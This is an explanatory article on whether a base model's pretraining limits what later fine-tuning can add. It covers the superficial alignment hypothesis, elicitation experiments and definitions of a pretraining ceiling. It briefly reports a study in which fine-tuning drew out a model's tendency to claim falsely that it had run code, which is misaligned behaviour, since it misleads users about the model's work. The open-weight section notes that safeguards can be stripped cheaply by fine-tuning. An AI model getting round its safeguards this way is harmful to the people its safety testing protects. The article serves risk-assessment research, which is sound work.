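# Whether a base model's pretraining caps what later fine-tuning can add

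## What do pretraining and fine-tuning each do, and why does a ceiling matter?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large and broad body of text, which usually takes most of the computation. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any later training, however long. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, a coding tool or a solver of math problems. Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting skill comes from fine-tuning and how much was already there from pretraining. This matters in practice because many developers publish their models, which lets anyone train them further.

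### Tokens, parameters and loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It computes these probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, also called weights. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. Training changes the parameters but not the surrounding program.

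To know which way to change them, the training procedure needs a measure of error. The usual one is the next-token loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if it gave only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Averaged over a text of $T$ tokens this is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

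where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. After each batch of text the procedure works out in which direction every parameter would have to move to lower the loss, and moves each a small step that way.

Nobody has to label the pretraining text, because it already contains the next token the model must predict, so developers can use trillions of tokens. A model needs more than grammar to reach a low loss. Predicting the word after "The capital of Mongolia is" requires factual knowledge, and the ability to add helps in predicting the last line of a worked sum.

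### The stages of training

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a leading pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The run produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, as if continuing a quiz on a web page.

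Continued pretraining keeps the same loss but changes the text, often to a large collection from a single domain such as computer code or medicine. The boundary between pretraining and continued pretraining is partly a matter of labels. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes three steps: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of broad text, then 100 billion tokens heavy in code, mathematics and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents. Its "base" model is the result of all three. The middle step deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. A published "base model" may therefore have already been trained on text much like fine-tuning data, and anyone comparing it with its fine-tuned descendants has to account for that.

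In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts and pairs each with the answer the model should give. As in pretraining, the objective is the likelihood of the next token, but it is computed only over the tokens of the answer, with the prompt as context (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). The dataset is also much smaller and more selective than the one used in pretraining.

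In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task instead of copying a given answer. Each attempt is scored, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The scores can come from human preferences. In mathematics and programming, they often come from a simple program that compares the final number with the known one or runs the code against tests. Bengio and colleagues use the common name for this, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward can be as simple as pass or fail. In a chess experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model received 1 if it found every move of a puzzle's solution and 0 if it missed any. In language tasks, there are so many possible outputs that a network with random parameters would hardly ever earn such a reward. Shen, Li and colleagues point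 out that developers therefore always start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. In its simplest form, it is supervised fine-tuning on answers the teacher wrote. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

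The stages can repeat. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, became the best-known early example of using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason. It went through a small round of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then supervised fine-tuning on the best of its own outputs, then reinforcement learning again. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes this as the same pipeline "rolled twice".

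Fine-tuning does not have to change every parameter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. The trained matrices, called an adapter, can fit in a 35-megabyte file. They can also be merged into the original weights, after which the model runs as fast as before.

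### What the stages cost

Developers count training computation in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. The usual estimate, which Kaplan and colleagues derived, is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

with $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives $2N$ operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, $4N$. The estimate leaves out the part of the attention operation (the step that relates tokens to one another) that grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts attention at typically under 10% of the total for the models it covers. For models that switch on only some of their parameters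 for any one token, $N$ means the active ones.

Take a model of 7 billion parameters and pretrain it on 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 6.3\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Fine-tuning all the parameters of the same model on 1 billion tokens takes $4.2\times10^{19}$ FLOP, about 0.007% of the compute used for pretraining. The number of parameters cancels, so the ratio is just 1 billion tokens over 15 trillion.

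The gap in cost is just as wide. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second on each chip, and they price a chip at $2 an hour. At those rates, the 15 trillion tokens would take about 540,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.1 million, while the billion tokens would take 36 chip-hours and cost $72. An adapter reduces this cost less than its size suggests, because every token still has to pass through the whole network. Hu and colleagues' adapter raised training speed on GPT-3 from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per chip, or about a third. Adapters save more in memory and storage.

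Real training runs spend more than a billion tokens after pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the figures for two openly documented models. (The hypothesis in its title holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining.)

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Mid-training and long-text tokens | Tokens in later fine-tuning data |
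|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |

The last column is under 1% of the first for both models. But counts of training data understate the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate every attempt, including the useless ones, at roughly $2N$ operations per token. Initial pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, used about 40,700 chip-days. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which added 4,700 chip-days, or close to 12% of the pretraining figure. "Fine-tuning" can therefore mean anything from an afternoon's hobby project to a large industrial effort, and a claim about what it can or cannot do means little unless it specifies the amount.

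### Open weights and irreversible release

Some developers keep their parameters private and sell access through an interface, as Anthropic does with Claude, while others publish them. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights, where anyone may download and run the trained parameters, from open source, where the training data and code are also released. Most prominent open releases, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, are open-weight. Their licences sometimes forbid certain uses, but a licence is a contract and can't stop someone who is willing to break it.

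A company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat as a defining feature of the field. Hosting sites can take a model down, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, puts off many casual users. Copies remain on private disks and anywhere else people have uploaded them. The developer can neither force a correction on people who already have the file nor see what they do with it. By contrast, a closed provider that sells fine-tuning through its own interface can detect abuse and cut off the customer.

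The training stages matter for safety because fine-tuning can change a model after it has been tested. Before release, a developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the test covers only one set of parameters. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a case in which a model $A$ passes its evaluation, other people fine-tune it into $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, and some of these would have failed, but no one is obliged to test them. The risk from releasing $A$ therefore depends on both the original model and all its fine-tuned versions.

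People can change a released model for the worse by removing its safeguards or by adding harmful capabilities, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists both. The MAIAM paper estimates that removing safeguards takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars. This is elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has. A careful developer can allow for it by removing the refusals in-house and testing the resulting model. Adding a capability would be teaching, which is much harder to allow for because the model that needs testing does not exist yet.

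Two recent models suggest how far more training after pretraining can raise a score. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and in October announced K3.1 Pro, which Kimi's technical blog describes as a version of K3 with substantially more computation spent on that later training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A version trained with the cyberattack material that Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro's training solved 90.5%. Running the test on K3 in July would have given a score of about a third, even though the starting point for a much higher score was already on public servers. The figures don't show whether the extra training drew out an ability K3 already had or added a new one. They also come from the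 model's own maker, which used computation and data that few outsiders could match.

Tse and colleagues divide outsiders into four groups by what they could do with a model: ordinary users, who only run what they find; skilled developers with one machine and a LoRA toolkit; professional teams that can retrain the full model; and a few organisations with resources like the original developer's. Releasing the weights gives all four groups access at once, and a version modified by the best-equipped group can reach people who could never have produced it. Under the framework Tse and colleagues propose, developers should therefore judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning, and set a lower threshold for concern than for a closed model with the same test scores.

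### Two forms of the question

That advice presupposes that there is something definite to extract and that a developer can estimate it. These are separate matters.

The first question is whether a ceiling exists, meaning a score on a given task that no fine-tuning of a given base model can pass. This is worth asking only for a fixed budget, because someone with enough chips and text could keep training until nothing of the original parameters survived except their number and arrangement, which is building a new model. A pretraining ceiling is therefore the highest score on a task that fine-tuning a given base model can reach within a stated budget. The open questions are how far this ceiling lies above what the base model can already do and how much it depends on what went into pretraining.

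The second question is whether the developer could know the ceiling in advance, with only the base model, limited time for testing, and no way to try everything that thousands of strangers will try later. A ceiling might exist but be detectable only by using the whole budget, which would make it useless for deciding whether to release the model. Conversely, scores might never level off as the budget grows, but rise so regularly that a developer could extrapolate from a few small runs to estimate how far an attacker with a given amount of computation would get.

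## What is the case that fine-tuning only surfaces what pretraining taught?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, which reports a small experiment at Meta. They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, of all the kinds of text a base model can continue, fine-tuning picks out the kind in which someone answers a question helpfully. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

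"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. Of the examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The team wrote answers for another 200 and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the same helpful tone. The training used no reinforcement learning.

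Crowd workers then compared the resulting model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of each of five other models. The model, LIMA, won or tied against GPT-4 in 43% of cases, Anthropic's Claude in 46%, Google's Bard in 58%, and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Two smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Training 7-billion-parameter models on up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve the quality of their answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations can't contain much of the knowledge needed to hold one, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

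That inference seems right about what a small amount of fine-tuning can do. It leaves open whether extensive fine-tuning could do more, and that determines whether pretraining sets a ceiling.

### What preference tests reward

LIMA's test prompts were requests for things like parenting advice, recipes and comedy sketches, which have no answer key. A strong base model can already produce plenty of relevant material for these, so two competing answers will differ largely in organisation, tone and length, which a thousand good examples can teach. A reader choosing between two answers may also miss a mistake in the better laid-out one. Both effects make fine-tuning look more superficial than it would on a test with right and wrong answers.

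In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed how much preference judgments can distort a comparison of models. They fine-tuned one copy of the Llama-3 8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the math version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the math version 0.24% of the time, and the rest were ties.

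GPT-4o may not judge answers as crowd workers do, although Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The distortion also did not appear on factual questions that take several steps, where the same judge favoured the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. Response length may also matter. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses beat fine-tuning on LIMA's carefully selected examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long responses contain more to learn from, but a judge's preference for long answers would help produce the same result.

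Once accuracy replaces preference, the plateau disappears. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Every doubling of the data therefore multiplies accuracy by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. This can't continue past 100%, so the formula only describes the range they tested. They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Errors of format had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set. The hypothesis describes the first kind of improvement well. The second needs some other account, or at least a broader one.

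For their last experiment, on knowledge, they collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the base model's pretraining text ends, and wrote two questions about each, one direct and one requiring a further step. A model they had first fine-tuned on multi-step question answering learned and used the events better than the untouched base model. The test isn't very clean, because the fine-tuned model answered 32% of the direct questions before it had seen any of the events, against 8% for the base model, so some answers must have been guessable. Still, the result contradicts the strictest version of the hypothesis, that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

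### Prompting without training

Prompting gives the most direct evidence of elicitation because it doesn't change the model's weights. If a base model performs well after reading a short general prompt, it must have had the ability already.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how often fine-tuning changes the token a model would choose next. They had Llama-2-chat, the assistant version of Llama-2, answer 1,000 prompts by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and partial answer and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or the openings of refusals, and they clustered near the start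 of an answer. Two other pairs of base and fine-tuned models behaved similarly.

The team's prompting method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens before every question, consisting of three sample exchanges and a general instruction. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the official chat version's 4.67. Mistral-7B with URIAL also beat its fine-tuned counterpart, 4.63 to 4.44, but the smallest Llama-2 model with URIAL scored slightly below its fine-tuned counterpart.

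These are again preference-style grades. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* found that URIAL still trailed instruction fine-tuning on MT-Bench, another conversation benchmark, and that the gap was larger for more capable base models. Lin and colleagues report weak results on coding and mathematics, and accept that those tasks and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

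Counting changed tokens can also understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a few tokens can decide whether an answer is right. The base model in this comparison always continues from text that the chat model wrote. If the chat model opens with "To find the total cost" where the base model would have guessed a number, the base model may predict the rest of the answer well, even though it would never have produced it alone.

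A more careful attempt to separate surface from substance comes from Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. In a language model, a long stack of layers turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, and one final matrix $W$ turns $h$ into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the stack and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to the final matrix, so that the base model's predictions

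$$(W + \Delta W)\,h$$

came as close as possible to those of the chat model. The corrected model can choose different words, but it can't process the text any differently. Whatever it gains, they call superficial. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 they found:

| Version | GSM8K problems solved | TruthfulQA answers true and informative | Toxicity score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 |
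| Base model with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 0.00 |
| Base model fine-tuned on LIMA data | 5.8% | 42% | 0.86 |
| Base model with new final matrix | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 |

The new final matrix reproduced all of the chat model's gains in safety and toxicity. On average across this model and a 13-billion-parameter one, it reproduced 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one example of the remaining gap, both models were asked for the price of an order of pastries. The corrected model set out the same steps as the chat model and got each of them right, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of the chat model's correct answer, 694. A count of changed tokens would barely reflect this error because the answers differ by only one digit.

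### Very small changes to the weights

Researchers can also measure how much of a network fine-tuning has to change. One hundred 16-bit parameters hold at most 200 bytes of information. If training so few parameters produces a large gain, they can hardly contain the skill itself. They must be activating an ability already present in the other billions of parameters.

Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, picked parameters at random, trained only those, and measured how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning they got:

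$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s_k - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{base}}},$$

where $s_k$ is the score after training $k$ parameters, $s_{\text{base}}$ the score before fine-tuning and $s_{\text{full}}$ the score after training all of them. Between 10 and 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap. Thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The relationship followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve and held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

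The denominator is the gain from one fine-tuning run on a particular set of data. The result suggests that most of what ordinary fine-tuning adds requires only a small change to the pretrained model, but a longer run on better data could raise $s_{\text{full}}$ and shrink the share that a few parameters recover.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further by choosing where the change acts. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, starts from the directions in which each weight matrix $W$ already has its strongest effect, which a standard factorisation supplies as $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$. To each matrix it adds a correction

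$$\Delta W = U\Sigma R V^{\top}, \qquad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

The matrices $P_i$ are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. All layers can share these numbers, so the total can be as low as one. With 13 of them (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and with 120 it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. Morris and colleagues think this is because a model that imitates a written solution has to learn its wording as well as its logic, whereas a pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit per attempt, all of it about whether the attempt succeeded.

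The paper's explanation for why 13 numbers can be enough is that the model already stores the knowledge and only its style has to change, for instance towards longer answers. A second series of experiments in the paper supports this. With a different prompt template and a baseline from earlier work, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, so much of the 15-point gain in the first series may have been available from a better prompt.

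The case is less certain on harder problems. Across six math benchmarks, training 196 parameters raised the same model's average from 40.3% to 53.2%, close to the 55.2% reached by full fine-tuning. For the math-specialised version of Qwen2.5, training 392 parameters recovered about 70% of the average gain. On its hardest benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition, that model went from 13.3% to 26.7% with 392 parameters trained and to 40.0% with all of them trained. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems, but it is in the direction one would expect if some of the gain required more than bringing out what the model had already learned. Morris and colleagues also note that they tested only mathematics, and that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining had included similar problems. Their main results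 also start from models that were already instruction-tuned.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, filled part of that gap by testing ten models from four families, including base models. They replaced the usual training procedure with a search that proposes values for a handful of adapter parameters, counts how many problems the model then solves, and uses the counts to choose the next values. With up to four parameters, this search matched or beat reinforcement learning on the same adapters. When it optimised the accuracy of the model's single most probable answer, it passed reinforcement learning's final result after about 2,000 attempted solutions, on average over the larger models. Each attempt was only marked right or wrong, so the search had received at most about 2,000 bits of information about the task, which seems too little to teach a model mathematics.

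A small change is good evidence of elicitation only if teaching new abilities takes a bigger one, which has to be tested by comparing the two. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for behaviours in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. An earlier search had found prompts that led one Qwen model to claim falsely that it had run some code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained a random 5% of an adapter's parameters on examples of each behaviour. The false claims reached 64% of their level under full adapter training, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. Training the whole adapter removed the difference, because the model could then learn all three. These are tendencies more than skills, since any such model can write an angry sentence. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports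 a similar contrast for abilities, including arithmetic and science questions. It counts the useful information a model absorbs in training, using a measure from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), and finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less than teaching. In many cases, a single example was enough for elicitation.

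This work weakens one of the objections to LIMA. Raghavendra and colleagues interpreted the steady rise they saw in GSM8K accuracy as learning to reason. But if another model can make a large gain on the same benchmark with 26 bytes of changes, better scores don't by themselves prove that fine-tuning taught reasoning. Supervised examples may just be a slow way of drawing out an ability the model already had.

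### Looking inside the network

Scores can only hint at whether an old mechanism or a new one produced an answer. Two studies looked at the mechanisms directly.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small artificial models whose abilities they knew exactly. They compiled some from a program directly into network weights and trained others on strings from an invented grammar. In one task, the original model counted how often one letter, such as *a*, appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. They arranged some of the fine-tuning data so that the two counts always differed by the same amount. The model could then keep counting *a* and add a constant, which gave the right answer on the training data but the wrong one wherever the pattern broke.

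"Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks" reports that fine-tuning typically adds a simple step, called a wrapper, on top of an ability the model already has. If the old ability computes $f(x)$, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is simple. Removing a few weights or neurons was often enough to remove the wrapper and restore the old behaviour. Briefly retraining on some of the original data also worked, even where the model had seemed to lose the ability. Experiments on language models trained on simple children's stories confirmed the pattern.

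The experiments show that fine-tuning tends to reuse a relevant ability when the model already has one. Jain and colleagues assume that large pretrained models nearly always will. They also study only fine-tuning on a smaller dataset, with steps often ten to a thousand times smaller than in pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about a long and heavily funded run. The counting example also shows that test scores can mislead, because a wrapper can look like a new skill until the test data change.

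Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested the language model Llama-7B on a simple memory task. The prompt lists seven boxes and their contents ("The apple is in Box F"), and the model has to identify what one of them contains. The base model gets 66% right. Two versions fine-tuned for arithmetic get 82%, although neither was trained on the box task.

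To find out why, the team identified a circuit of 72 attention heads that produces the answer in the base model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The team tested the circuit alone by replacing the output of every other head with its average value, which removes whatever those heads contribute to a particular answer. The circuit scored 66% in the base model, as much as the whole network. The same 72 heads scored 73% and 72% in the two arithmetic models, while randomly chosen sets of heads scored close to zero. The circuit worked the same way in all the models, by tracking the position of the right box in the text. When the researchers copied the internal signals of a fine-tuned model's circuit into the base model, the base model improved.

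Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism, and they stress that the old circuit accounts for at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. But the old circuit on its own supplies only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that fine-tuning added to accuracy, and the rest depend on other components. When the team repeated the search in the arithmetic models, it found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original circuit's heads. So fine-tuning both sharpened the old circuit and extended it, and whether the extension counts as surfacing or teaching depends on how one defines those terms.

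### A broader version of the claim

Nathan Lambert defends a version of the idea but drops the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he describes later training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours that the base model already has. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains most of its speed during the season by improving everything else. His example is OLMoE, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two releases with most of its pretraining unchanged.

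Lambert thinks LIMA got important intuitions right for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but he points out that those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, and that more and better data keep helping. He also argues that fine-tuning changes more than style, since a model that learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering solves problems it used to get wrong. He sees the success of reinforcement learning as the best evidence for elicitation, because training on a few thousand problems with checkable answers can achieve more than training on millions of worked solutions.

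On this view, fine-tuning could still improve a model enormously just by drawing out abilities it already has. Lambert holds that pretraining on the internet gives a model more latent potential than simple methods of instruction can bring out.

Citing Raghavendra and colleagues, he accepts that later training can teach new skills, and he expects that teaching may one day become more worthwhile than eliciting existing ones. For now he considers eliciting far more efficient. His "post-training" also includes the high-quality text that developers add towards the end of pretraining. That text may well supply new knowledge, so some of what he credits to elicitation could be teaching. He concedes that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, and says it is often safer to assume that it appeared in pretraining. That is a sensible working rule for an engineer, but it makes the claim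 difficult to refute, because almost any skill has some precursor in a large enough body of text.

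## How can a pretraining ceiling be defined so that it can be tested?

To test whether pretraining sets a ceiling, researchers need to define the ceiling so that an experiment could show it doesn't exist. They have proposed four definitions, which measure different things: how often the base model succeeds over many attempts, how long a program must be to bring out a skill, how much information training adds, and what a model can achieve on a limited budget.

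### Counting successes over many attempts

The simplest approach is to leave the base model untrained and let it attempt each problem many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The average of this over all problems in a benchmark is the model's pass@k.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, treat pass@k at large $k$ as the boundary of a model's reasoning ability to test whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its base. They argue that a problem is within the model's potential if at least one of the $k$ samples is correct, even if a user who asks once would almost never see a correct solution. According to *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes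 produces, so a high pass@k means there are correct solutions to learn from, while consistent failure over a vast number of samples suggests that the problem is out of reach.

In practice, researchers have to estimate $p$ from a finite number of samples, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, avoid this by drawing $n \geq k$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones and computing

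$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct one, so one minus the fraction estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. With 2 correct samples out of 200 and $k=100$, this estimate is 75%, whereas the simple formula with a 1% success rate gives 63%.

A more serious problem is that pass@k doesn't distinguish a rare skill from a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The table compares blind guessing with a real skill that works on 1% of attempts.

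| Attempts ($k$) | Skill that works 1% of the time | Blind guess among 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 3.2% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 22.6% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 64.1% |

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem in a set of probability problems when given 8,192 attempts at each. This is very weak evidence that the model understands probability, because the answers took only 30 different values, and 128 blind guesses among 30 values would include the right one 98.7% of the time. And because a language model gives every token at least some probability, pass@k tends to 100% on any problem as $k$ grows. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large $k$ even random tokens would produce a correct solution, but they reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which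 is few enough to run in practice.

There are several ways to limit the role of luck. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of $k$ between 2 and 32, although 32 attempts would usually miss the 1% skill in the table. Yue and colleagues took the GSM8K problems that the base model solved at least once but on fewer than 5% of attempts, and read every solution that ended in the right answer. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME problems, leaving aside one unclear case. So luck explains few of the successes on those two benchmarks, at least at the values of $k$ they used. Luck is rarely a problem in programming, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

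Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. Writing this share as $G(\tau)$, they show that

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Pass@k is thus an average of Cover@τ over all levels of reliability, with weights that concentrate near zero as $k$ grows. At $k=1{,}024$, half the weight falls on success rates below 0.07%. Choosing $\tau$ explicitly is an improvement, but the result depends heavily on the value chosen. Before the experiment's training, the same Qwen model was tested on five kinds of math problem that differed somewhat from the training data. It solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. A low threshold can count lucky guesses as ability, while a high one excludes the unreliable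 abilities that elicitation is supposed to make reliable.

Even if pass@k could be fully corrected for luck, it would not measure a ceiling, because it describes the model before fine-tuning. A base model may fail a thousand times because the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of answer to give, and a few examples could fix that. Fine-tuning can also add information the base model never had. A low pass@k is a warning to anyone planning to use reinforcement learning alone, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on what other training could do.

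### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, instead ask how much someone has to add to a model's weights to get a given score. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and weights $\theta$, they define the task complexity as

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\geq\delta\}.$$

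Here $P$ is a computer program that has access to the model, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of school math problems would presumably have to be very long, since it must handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. If a short program can do the same with access to the weights, the weights must supply most of what the task requires. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many practical tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one.

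No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, a limitation that task complexity inherits from Kolmogorov complexity, the classical measure of how far a string can be compressed. But any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound, because the shortest one can't be longer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build such programs in three ways:

- A program can contain a prompt, which it places before every question.
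- It can contain training examples and the code for fine-tuning on them. When someone runs the program, it first trains the model and then answers the questions.
- It can contain the parameters of a finished adapter, normally at 16 bits each.

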